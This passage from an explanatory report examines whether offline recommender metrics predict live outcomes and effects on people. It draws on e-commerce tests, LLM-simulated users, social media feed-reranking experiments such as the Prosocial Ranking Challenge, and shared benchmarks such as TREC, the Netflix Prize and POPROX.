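The narrow intervals can make the evidence look stronger than it is. There were millions of displays but only five settings, and so only five values of each offline measure. All five settings came from one model, and changing the weights changed many things about the recommendations at once, so the price or familiarity of the recommended products might have predicted the outcomes just as well. The experiment supports using these measures to adjust this model at OTTO, but it provides little evidence that they could be used to choose between this model and a completely different one.

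### Repeating the method with a value as the outcome

The five steps also work for outcomes other than sales. The regional newspaper could ask a random sample of readers, at the end of a visit, whether they had learned anything new about the election. The model's two tasks would be predicting clicks and predicting a "yes" to this question, using answers collected beforehand. The candidate offline measures might be NDCG based on clicks, NDCG based on the earlier answers, and the divergence from equal party coverage. The regression would show which of these measures, if any, predicted the share of readers who said yes.

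A few changes would make the result more convincing. The newspaper should write down beforehand which measure it expects to predict the answers. It should ask every group the same question at the same rate and check that similar shares reply, because a setting that drives dissatisfied readers away will leave a happier group of respondents. It should treat each reader as one observation, since visits by the same person are not independent. It should also repeat the test with a different type of model, which would address the main weakness of the OTTO experiment.

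The main obstacle is the number of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each group needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

answers, where p is the share who say yes and d is the difference. If about 60% say yes and the difference is 2 percentage points, each group needs 9,600 answers. At a reply rate of 2%, the newspaper would have to ask 480,000 readers per group, which is out of reach for a regional paper. A difference of 10 points needs only 384 answers per group, or about 19,000 readers asked. A small publisher should therefore compare a few very different settings and leave fine adjustments to larger platforms.

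### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how much the tested systems differed from the one that produced the log. OTTO compared five versions of a model trained on its own shoppers' behaviour, and logs are most reliable for evaluating modest changes like these. Garcin's team included random selection, which can't be evaluated fairly from a log of popular articles. This matters for values because the most interesting alternatives often differ greatly from the current system. A newspaper that wants to move from a click-based feed to equal party coverage is closer to swissinfo.ch's situation than to OTTO's.

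The overall correlation also depends on how widely the systems vary in quality. The eleven recommenders in the simulations included one that chose at random and one that knew every user's true ratings. Almost any sensible measure will put those two in the right order, which raises the correlation. Companies usually have to choose between several good systems, and among good systems in the simulations, offline gains brought little improvement.

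When only a few systems are compared, an offline measure can closely match live results by chance. A measure unrelated to the live outcome will still rank five systems with a Kendall's tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. A team that tries ten such measures, each independent of the others, has a 71% chance that at least one will reach 0.6. With 12 systems, the chance for a single measure is below 1%. A team that has picked the best of many measures should therefore confirm it on new live tests before relying on it.

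Publication bias may distort how often offline and live results appear to agree, although none of these studies measured by how much. A surprising disagreement makes an interesting paper, while a company whose offline tests work as expected has little reason to announce it. The bias could instead favor agreement, since someone who proposes a new offline measure has more reason to publish if it works. Peska does report agreement in one case, a 2017 job recommendation contest in which most teams that reached the live phase maintained their offline performance. A register of live tests, with offline predictions recorded before each test began, would show how often predictions and live results agree.

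### Simulated users

Some researchers hope to close the gap between offline and live testing by using language models to simulate users. Simulated users can respond to any recommendation, including ones that don't appear in any log, and testing on them doesn't expose real people to a bad system.

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Agent4Rec, which creates 1,000 such agents from the histories of real users. For each agent, a language model reads a list of 25 films that the real user rated and summarizes that person's tastes. The agent's profile also records how active the person was, how varied their choices were and how closely their ratings followed the average. The agent then sees pages of four films, decides which to watch, rates them and notes how it feels. A memory stores these events, along with the agent's satisfaction and tiredness.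 After each page the agent continues or leaves, and when it leaves it rates the recommender from 1 to 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents by giving each one 20 films and asking it to pick those its human counterpart had rated. When 10 of the 20 were correct, 69% of the agents' picks were right. When only two were correct, the share fell to 21%, because the agents picked about the same number of films either way. The agents also gave very few ratings of 1 or 2. The researchers attribute this to the language model's prior knowledge of which films had poor reputations, which led the agents to avoid them. Real people do watch bad films, and a test of whether a recommender wastes people's time needs to include those cases.

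*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) tried to make the agents more lifelike. A language model proposes five personas for each real user, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. The system keeps the persona that rates the user's own past choices highest relative to other people's. Agents also receive descriptions of items' pictures and an instruction about how picky to be, which counteracts language models' tendency to rate everything favorably. Before acting, an agent checks its decision against its persona and memories.

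In one comparison on a food platform, Bougie and Watanabe used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings. Users visited an average of 3.21 pages with the existing system, 3.26 with settings chosen using offline NDCG, and 3.87 with settings chosen using SimUSER's simulated users.

Agents in these two systems mostly follow written instructions. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a fairly small language model on records of human sessions, using two exercises. In one, the model is given a description of a page and an action, such as clicking on a product, and predicts the next page. In the other, it is given a moment from a real session and proposes three actions the person did not take. The system works out where each would have led, and the model writes an explanation of why the person's actual choice was better. The model then trains on both the explanation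 and the choice.

AlignUSER predicted a person's exact next action 51% of the time on records of real online shopping, compared with 24% for SimUSER and 22% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without such training. The purchase rate of AlignUSER's agents was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate, while SimUSER's was 9.9 points off.

Bougie and colleagues also compared the agents with 55 past live tests on a large food recommendation platform. For each version of the recommender, they used the simulator to estimate the average number of pages visited. They then calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the real figures. AlignUSER+, which adds a more elaborate memory, had the highest correlation, and the standard AlignUSER also had a clearly higher correlation than SimUSER.

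This comparison covers 55 tests, far more than the five services in the 2023 study, which makes it the broadest comparison with live results described here. However, a correlation across many tests does not show in how many of them the simulator would have picked the better version, which is what a company needs to know. The tests were already over, so the next step would be to publish predictions before new tests begin. The platform's data are also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

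### Whether an agent can register regret

An agent that predicts page visits well may still fail to predict whether people feel their time was well spent. Suppose 100 people watch a video to the end and 30 of them later say they regret it. An agent that always watches to the end and reports being satisfied matches the viewing behaviour of all 100 people but misses all 30 cases of regret.

AlignUSER's training could make this worse, because the model has to explain why the person's choice was better, which assumes that it was. If someone bought a jacket on impulse and returned it a week later, the session record would end with the purchase, and the model would learn from an explanation of why buying the jacket was wise. Stray and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that many people, looking back, report watching more television than they endorse. A simulator trained on their viewing would reproduce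 how much they watched, but not their later judgment that it was too much.

The satisfaction scores do not fill the gap, because in all three projects the agent rates its own experience, and the researchers check that agents prefer advanced recommenders to random ones, which is a very easy test. SimUSER and AlignUSER both used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge how lifelike the behaviour was. A stronger language model might well predict clicks better, but it would still need examples of regret to learn from.

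Another difficulty is that simulated sessions are short, while harm from a feed often comes from months of use. Bougie and colleagues note that their sessions last a few dozen steps at most, and that simulating news reading and social media feeds may need agents with lasting memories and long-term goals. They advise using artificial users alongside human feedback, never as a replacement for it.

Researchers could test whether agents register regret by showing them the same feeds that real people had received, then comparing the agents' answers with what those people said a day or a month later. The people whose answers contradicted their behaviour should get a separate score, because agents that merely copy behaviour will fail on those cases. Self-harm content and gambling adverts would also need separate scores, like the rare sensitivities in SafeRec.

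### What the live results measured

Almost all the live outcomes in these studies were commercial. Garcin's team, Peska and Vojtas, and Kasalický and colleagues counted clicks or visits. OTTO counted clicks, orders and units sold, and the food platform counted pages. Krauth and colleagues used ratings, but from simulated users. Businesses have good reasons to care about these results, and some of the results overlap with what users want, since people seldom keep using a service they find worthless.

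Clicks and other behaviour on a platform remain a poor guide to most of the values discussed so far. Stray and colleagues concluded in their 2022 synthesis that outcomes such as well-being probably cannot be identified from this behaviour alone, so experiments that measure attitudes or well-being directly are necessary. Without them, an offline measure that predicted clicks perfectly might only help the regional newspaper choose the recommender that shows the most clickbait.

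## Checking whether a measure tracks effects on people

Suppose the regional newspaper's editors believe that equal coverage of the four parties leaves voters better informed. If they are right, readers with more equal feeds should know more about the parties' plans by election day than readers with less equal feeds. If both groups know about the same amount, the editors can still defend equal coverage as fair to the parties, but they can't cite the score as evidence that voters are better informed.

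Adapted to effects on people, the OTTO method becomes a test with six steps:

1. Name the human outcome, the way to measure it and the smallest change worth having, and publish them in advance with the expected direction.
2. Pick recommenders whose scores on the offline measure are far apart and which reach those scores in different ways. If every high-scoring system also shows more news, nobody can tell whether the score or the news made the difference.
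3. Calculate each recommender's score on stored data, or on feeds from people outside the experiment.
4. Randomly assign people to the recommenders and to a control group. Measure the outcome before and after, and record who drops out.
5. Estimate each recommender's effect on the outcome, and check whether the systems that changed the score most also changed the outcome most.
6. Run the same check on rival measures, such as clicks, and repeat the test with new recommenders.

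### How many recommenders it takes

As in the OTTO experiment, each recommender gives only one data point, its score paired with its effect, however many users it has. If the correlation between score and effect is 0.5 across five recommenders, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be close to perfect or fairly strong in the wrong direction. For the same correlation, the interval is 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 recommenders and 0.26 to 0.68 with 50. With only five, the correlation would have to be about 0.88 before the interval excluded zero.

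More users per recommender help in a different way, by making each estimated effect more precise. Random error in the results pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation between recommenders that reflects real differences. If the score has no measurement error but only a quarter of the variation in outcomes is real, a true correlation of 0.8 will be measured as 0.4.

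Error can also inflate a correlation. If chance puts more contented people in one group, that group may both read more and report more satisfaction, even though the recommender caused neither. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) separates this shared error from real agreement between a measure and an outcome. Taking the score from other people's data, as in step 3, avoids the problem. The paper also compares 70 measures from one platform's past experiments. The platform cared most about its profit up to four weeks after each experiment, but this was the least reliable measure because slow and important outcomes are hard to measure in a short time.

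Companies with many past experiments can correct for some of this. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) estimates the real effects behind the noisy results of many recommender experiments, then combines several short-term measures into one that best tracks a long-term goal. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes a trade-off in which measures that react readily in a short experiment tend to be worse at detecting long-term changes. Academics who study well-being or political hostility rarely have many past experiments to draw on, so they have to run the experiments themselves.

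### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Engagement is the measure that most needs this test, because so many platforms rank by it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension saved the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, which appeared in random order.

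Differences here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers normally vary. Compared with the newest posts, the algorithm's posts were angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Readers wanted to see the algorithm's posts slightly more overall (0.06), but its political posts less (0.18). Twitter's own live tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So for political posts, time spent and readers' own judgement favoured different feeds.

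Milli and colleagues also built a third list by ranking the same posts by whether each person said they wanted to see them. This list had less hostility than the algorithm's, so a simple hostility score would predict warmer feelings towards opponents, but the researchers found no significant difference in those feelings. This is probably because the list removed attacks on the reader's own side but kept about as many attacks on the other side. A useful hostility score would therefore have to record who is attacking whom. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of those without attacks on the other side, readers saw far fewer such attacks and no more posts from their own side.

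The audit compared only three ways of ranking, and the third could choose from only about 20 posts per person. The audit also measured feelings immediately after each post, and those feelings may not last.

### Reranking hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that changed what people saw on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's cooperation. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension sent each feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of the features counted as hostile. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs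 via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had introduced this way of turning social science measures into a ranking score.

For three days the researchers changed nothing. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra hostile posts into others', choosing ones that agreed with the reader's politics. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024):

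| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth in short surveys inside the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

This is good evidence that a content score can track an attitude, because raising or lowering the score moved the attitude in the predicted direction. But the effects were not proportional to the change in exposure. Removing nine in ten hostile posts changed the attitude about as much as adding a quarter more, so the score seems to predict the direction of a change in attitude better than its size. The intervals are wide enough that the two effects could really differ, and the added posts came from other participants' feeds, so they may have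 been of a kind the reader seldom saw.

A simpler score might have worked as well. In an exploratory analysis, three of the eight features predicted colder feelings: animosity towards the other party, opposition to cooperation, and biased evaluation of facts. Piccardi and colleagues did not test an alternative score, such as one for general rudeness.

Likes, reposts and time spent did not change detectably in either experiment, so a company that recorded only engagement would have concluded that the reranking made no difference.

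### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election suggest the opposite. Academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users, then measured those users' political attitudes.

An obvious offline measure of a "filter bubble" is the share of posts that come from sources with the reader's own politics. In an experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that polarization did not change detectably when Facebook showed people less from such sources (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast with one of the researchers, reports the same result for two other changes, limiting reshared posts and showing the newest posts first.

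*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by the research institute IDDP, reports that people spent much less time on the platforms with the newest-first feed. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. Someone judging the feed by incivility would have expected attitudes to improve, while someone judging it by untrustworthy content would have expected harm. The effects may have cancelled out, or neither score may matter much for polarization.

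These results conflict with the experiment on X less directly than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts they thought harmful, while the Meta experiments changed the source or order of posts regardless of whether they were harmful.

Past exposure may also matter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the earlier Meta studies could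 not tell whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views. A test that only removes something can therefore miss harm that has already happened, so it is better to change the score in both directions.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Jonathan Stray, who led the 2021 paper that called for standard tests, later led a large experiment that comes close to being a standard test. In January 2024, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, invited anyone to submit a better ranking algorithm for social media and offered $60,000 in prizes. Up to ten finalists would get $1,000 each and a share of $50,000 if they delivered working software. Expert judges would help choose up to five rankers to test on real users.

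All the rankers used the same software interface. The server sent each ranker a list of posts with their text, authors and engagement figures, and the ranker returned the post IDs in a new order. It could also leave out posts or add new ones. Under the competition's rules, a finalist's ranker had to answer within about a tenth of a second and could not call outside services. The shared interface let the team test very different ideas using the same extension, platforms and surveys.

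The organisers estimated that each ranker would cost about $50,000 to test, mainly to recruit and pay participants. They planned for 1,500 people per ranker, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the results for five rankers. Three won the competition. The team added two more built on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund those two. The classifiers score posts for "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One ranker, Uprank Bridging, sorts posts by their average bridging score. The other uses

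score = bridging average − ½ × divisive rhetoric average − ½ × toxicity average

where divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering and stereotyping. A post with averages of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3. It would rank below a duller post with a bridging average of 0.4 and nothing divisive or toxic, although Uprank Bridging would put it first.

More than 250,000 people started the screening process, and about 17,000 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The rankers started on different dates, so by the final survey in January, the two Jigsaw-based rankers had been running for about four months and the other three rankers for about three months, or slightly less on Facebook. Only 3,739 people completed that survey, although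 the researchers found no sign that people dropped out at different rates under different rankers.

### Small effects on ten outcomes

The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes: mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, affective polarization, empathy between the parties, political knowledge, meaningful connection, experiences on the platforms, negative emotions, and use of social media. The team later merged meaningful connection and experiences on the platforms because both came from the same existing questionnaire.

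Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The team's index combined this gap with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on the 100-point scale. The rankers reduced this gap by about 1.5 points, a result that narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

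Reported experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The team detected no effect on well-being, political knowledge, empathy or either outcome about violence. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

With so many outcomes, one or two may look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten outcomes requires a p-value below 0.005. The worsening of people's experiences would pass, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. The evidence that the rankers made social media less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

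Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 in the experiment on X, but the 2.1 is a rise in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a narrowing of the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, and whether that is an improvement depends on why one wants less polarization.

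The table shows each ranker's effects. Effects on polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and the desirable effects are lower polarization and higher experience.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
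| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic and divisive ones down | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

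Only Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had statistically significant effects on polarization. Only Add News and Challenging Stereotypes significantly worsened people's experiences.

In the paper's headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, so the fall there is about 7%, which a company would notice. But the notes to two supplementary tables describe very similar figures as minutes per hour of earlier use. If that unit is right, the changes are smaller than 1%.

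The headline figures are also within 0.001 minutes of those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, so they may not represent all five rankers. The simple average of the five estimates for X is a rise of 0.13 minutes. The estimates for individual rankers are safer to rely on, and in them the effect on engagement seems to depend on both the ranker and the platform.

### Whether content scores predicted the outcomes

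The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has most of what step 5 requires: five rankers, surveys, and a record of 196 million items that participants saw. The researchers planned to report the average toxicity of those items but left this to a companion study. They write in a blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that they have not yet analysed the text, so nobody yet knows whether the rankers that lowered toxicity most, or raised bridging most, also reduced polarization most.

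The comparison would have little power anyway. If all five rankers had the same true effect on polarization, chance would spread their estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.015, and the observed standard deviation is 0.016. Even the difference between the best and worst rankers, 0.033, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.07. The order of the rankers in the table could easily be due to chance, so a content score that matched it would not show that the score tracks effects on people.

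The results give some hints about particular scores. Sorting by bridging alone had no detectable effect on polarization. Sorting by bridging and penalising toxicity did have an effect, but the difference between the two rankers was not significant. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization without moving or removing any toxic posts, so toxicity is unlikely to be the only thing that affects polarization. More news from reliable outlets did not detectably improve people's knowledge of recent events. The share of reliable news in a feed may therefore be a poor measure of how informed people are, though the knowledge test had only five headlines per survey.

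Some classifiers also failed to measure what their names suggested. The "nuance" classifier had done well on labelled test data, but in use it mostly detected long comments, so the team removed it. The researchers did not systematically validate the language model's predictions of what both parties would value. In a talk, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, team member Budak (2026) discusses difficulties of such research, including reliance on toxicity scores and the construction of outcomes.

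A test large enough to validate a measure would be expensive. The team spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 for each person in the final sample. At that rate, testing fifty rankers with 1,400 people each would cost about $3 million for 70,000 participants, not counting engineers' pay. At the same conversion rate, the team would have to screen nearly two million people. It reports that it had already saturated the market research industry for a few weeks. Outsiders could hardly recruit that many people, though a platform could do so easily.

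### Dose, duration and changing everyone's feed

Participants in the Challenge may have had little exposure to the changed feeds. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the feeds on their phones stayed the same, and people qualified if at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop. They averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms with the extension running. In the experiment on X, people averaged 44 minutes a day, though half of them spent less than 20 and the two teams measured time differently. Changing the whole feed might have a larger effect, but nobody can calculate it by scaling up the result, because the effect on X was not proportional to exposure.

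The Challenge's long duration is a strength, because a change that wears off after a week is of little use to a platform. The effects it measured were still detectable after months, and Stray and colleagues suspect they are stable, since users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, measured attitudes only until the day after their experiment.

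Neither experiment could show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits in that case, because less polarized people share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would write differently if constructive posts reached more readers. But the benefits could also be smaller, because writers who know that a classifier's scores determine how many people see their posts can learn to write what scores well. If the nuance score had stayed in use, they might have learned to write longer comments. A platform could investigate this by changing the feed for whole communities chosen at random, such as groups of Reddit forums, and comparing what their members write with what members of other communities write.

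The platform may matter as much as the dose. When the team left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 and no longer significant. That estimate is too uncertain to show that the effect came from X. But the clearest positive result also comes from X, while the null results come from Facebook and Instagram four years earlier. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

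### Which measures have passed

None of the measures discussed so far has passed the full test, with enough recommenders to show that bigger changes in the score go with bigger changes in people. Some have faced a weaker version, in which researchers changed the score once or twice and watched the outcome:

| Measure | Domain | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile political posts, eight-feature score | X | Warmth towards the other party | Passed in both directions over one week |
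| Bridging minus divisive rhetoric and toxicity | Facebook, X, Reddit | Affective polarization | Small improvement from one ranker |
| Bridging alone | Facebook, X, Reddit | Affective polarization | No detectable effect |
| Share of reliable news | Facebook, X, Reddit | Polarization; political knowledge | Small improvement in polarization, none detected in knowledge |
| Share of like-minded sources | Facebook | Polarization | No detectable effect |
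| Engagement | Twitter | Wish to see political posts | Failed, since the engagement-based feed did worse |
| Predicted survey answers | Short video | Users' own ratings | Passed in live tests of single changes at Meta and Kuaishou |
| Activation and alternative voices | News | Tolerance, political participation | Very small effects at best in one session |

The first row supports using the hostility score to compare political feeds on X. It gives little reason to trust the same score on a music service, in another country, or as a measure of well-being, which no ranker in the Challenge detectably changed.

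The studies covered here don't apply even the weaker test to many of the other measures. SafeRec's violation rate might predict how often a film upsets someone, but the films were checked by reviewers, not by viewers who had the sensitivities. Topic calibration might leave readers more satisfied, or it might bore them. Testing exposure measures would require following the incomes of musicians or sellers for months after a platform changed its rankings.

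## Setting up and maintaining a shared protocol

A test large enough to validate even one measure would cost more than most research groups can raise, so they have a practical reason to share the work. Stray and colleagues predicted in 2021 that sharing would also speed up the whole field, which is harder to establish. Records from two earlier shared tests, one in text search and one in film ratings, can help in judging that prediction.

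### Text search

In the early 1990s, researchers tested search systems on small collections, and each group had its own way of scoring the results. The largest collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. In 1992 the US standards agency NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which gave every participant the same documents and queries, along with judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. TREC's first collection held about 750,000 documents. Participants met every year to compare results.

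Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated TREC's costs and benefits. The program cost $29 million between 1991 and 2009, and its users spent about $1 million more to adopt its resources. Researchers at the surveyed organisations gained $105 million in benefits, or $153 million with an allowance for other organisations. After discounting, each dollar spent produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

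These figures depend on researchers' own estimates of what TREC had been worth to them, and 77 of the 93 American respondents had attended its workshops. Respondents also credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, although nobody could observe how search would have developed without it. Rowe and colleagues cite firmer evidence from a test in which developers ran successive versions of their search system on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20% to 25% a year up to 1997. The queries had not become easier, because every version ran on the same ones, but the developers had known them for years.

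TREC's history also suggests that a shared protocol can stay useful longer than a shared dataset. In the survey, 71% of the American respondents had used TREC's evaluation methods on other collections. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC's influence on web search faded from the early 2000s because its collections did not keep up with the size of the web.

None of this tested human values. People can judge whether a document answers a query by reading it, but they can't tell from reading a list of articles how well informed it will leave someone a month later.

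### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a film rental company, published about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict a set of withheld ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that more than 50,000 people took part in the contest. Netflix's system had an error of 0.9525 stars. In July 2009, after almost three years, the winners reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%, or just under a tenth of a star.

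Most of the practical benefit came in the first year. The leading team of 2007 improved on Netflix's system by 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix put the two best algorithms into service, according to Amatriain's insider account, *Big & Personal* (2013). Together they had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% lower than the old system's. Netflix also evaluated some of the methods in the final winning entry, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then the company had moved from predicting ratings to choosing and ordering what appeared on each customer's screen. It later replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

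The Netflix Prize is good evidence that a public target with a clear score attracts effort and produces better scores. It is much weaker evidence that customers benefited. Amatriain calls rating error a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations, and the contest included no check of the proxy against customers' experience.

### Three shared tests for news

News recommendation has had several shared tests. *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*, an overview of such projects, describes CLEF NewsREEL as the closest predecessor of the current ones. From 2014 to 2017, research teams in this European evaluation campaign connected their recommenders to real news websites through the advertising company plista. A website sent a request, a team's system answered within a time limit, and the team received data on what readers did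 next. Teams could also work on a replay task that used recorded requests. After 2017, the campaign moved to another organiser and continued only offline.

The 2024 RecSys Challenge, the contest based on EB-NeRD, had no live stage. Although its organisers were interested in editorial values, it ranked entrants only on how well they predicted clicks, so an entrant who gave up a little accuracy for a more diverse list would have placed lower. Organisers who want to encourage diversity need rules that make it affect the ranking.

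POPROX is a more permanent arrangement. Researchers at five US universities run it with a $2 million federal grant, according to the University of Minnesota. Since January 2025 it has sent subscribers a daily newsletter with ten Associated Press stories. Subscribers consent to take part in research, and outside researchers can replace the recommender for some of them. POPROX supplies the readers, news and surveys, and the outside researchers provide their own code, computers and ethics approval.

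Its weekly survey rotates through different aspects of the reading experience over five weeks, asking one question about each. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* gives a good reason for surveying readers: many people read the headlines in a newsletter and never click, so a click log cannot show whether they are satisfied. But subscribers are unpaid, and few answer.

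| Shared test | Main cost | What it provided | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsREEL | Publishers' live traffic, and fast, reliable systems from each team | Live reactions to outside recommenders, plus a repeatable offline task | Readers' own opinions, and a live service that lasted |
| RecSys Challenge 2024 | A publisher's data and the organisers' work | A large public dataset with full text | Live reactions, and a winner chosen for anything besides accuracy |
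| POPROX | $2 million grant and continuing recruitment | Consenting readers, experiments lasting weeks, surveys | Readers outside the US, other news sources, enough survey answers |

### What POPROX has found so far

*Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week POPROX experiment with 120 readers. One group received stories that matched the topics of their past reading. For a second group, the recommender also matched the newsletter's mix of domestic and world news to the mix the Associated Press had published that day. A third group's stories were chosen in the same way as the second's, but a language model rewrote some headlines to connect unfamiliar stories with ones the reader had opened before.

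The researchers measured the gap between each reader's mix and the Associated Press's with a relative of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Compared with the first group, the second group's gap was about 97% smaller for the stories readers received and 93% smaller for the stories they clicked. The reduction for received stories is nearly automatic, because the recommender was designed to minimise that same divergence. The reduction for clicks is more informative, but it would also appear if people clicked on domestic and world stories at equal rates. It shows that readers did not undo the change, but not that they learned more about the world.

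Sun and colleagues found no significant overall change in clicks and no evidence that the balanced selection reduced engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a reduction. They estimate that the odds of a click were 1.5 times as high in the second group, with a p-value of 0.36, which implies a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.6. Only 67 of the 120 readers clicked on anything.

The survey results are even weaker because only 28 people answered any survey. Agreement that newsletters should offer a variety of domestic and international news fell by about 14% in the group without the balanced selection and held steady in the other two groups. The researchers suggest that long exposure to balanced news may make readers more civic-minded. But each group had only about nine respondents, so one person's change of mind would move the result by 11 percentage points.

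### Stating the value

Suppose the regional newspaper wants to turn its election test into a standard and persuades five other publishers in the same country to join. They first need a sentence that all six can agree on, such as "Before an election, readers should encounter the positions of the parties standing in it." They will probably disagree about what this requires. The newspaper wants the four parties to get equal attention, while a public broadcaster wants attention to be proportional to their support, which is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

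The standard can report a separate score for each reference, as suggested earlier for news diversity. On the scale used in the newspaper's own test, a recommender that gives each party 25% of the attention has a divergence of 0 from the equal reference and 0.20 from the proportional one. These scores are reversed for a recommender that divides attention in proportion to party support.

This could still impose one community's values, because somebody has to choose which references to include and what counts as a party. In a country where the main division is between regions or religions, counting party mentions might miss what matters most. The best answer is to limit each standard to one country and one value, and to let any group use the same labels to publish scores against another reference. A movement that the six publishers left out could then show how little attention it gets. Someone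 would still need to label the articles that mention it, so the standard's budget should cover such requests.

### Documenting the data and protecting readers

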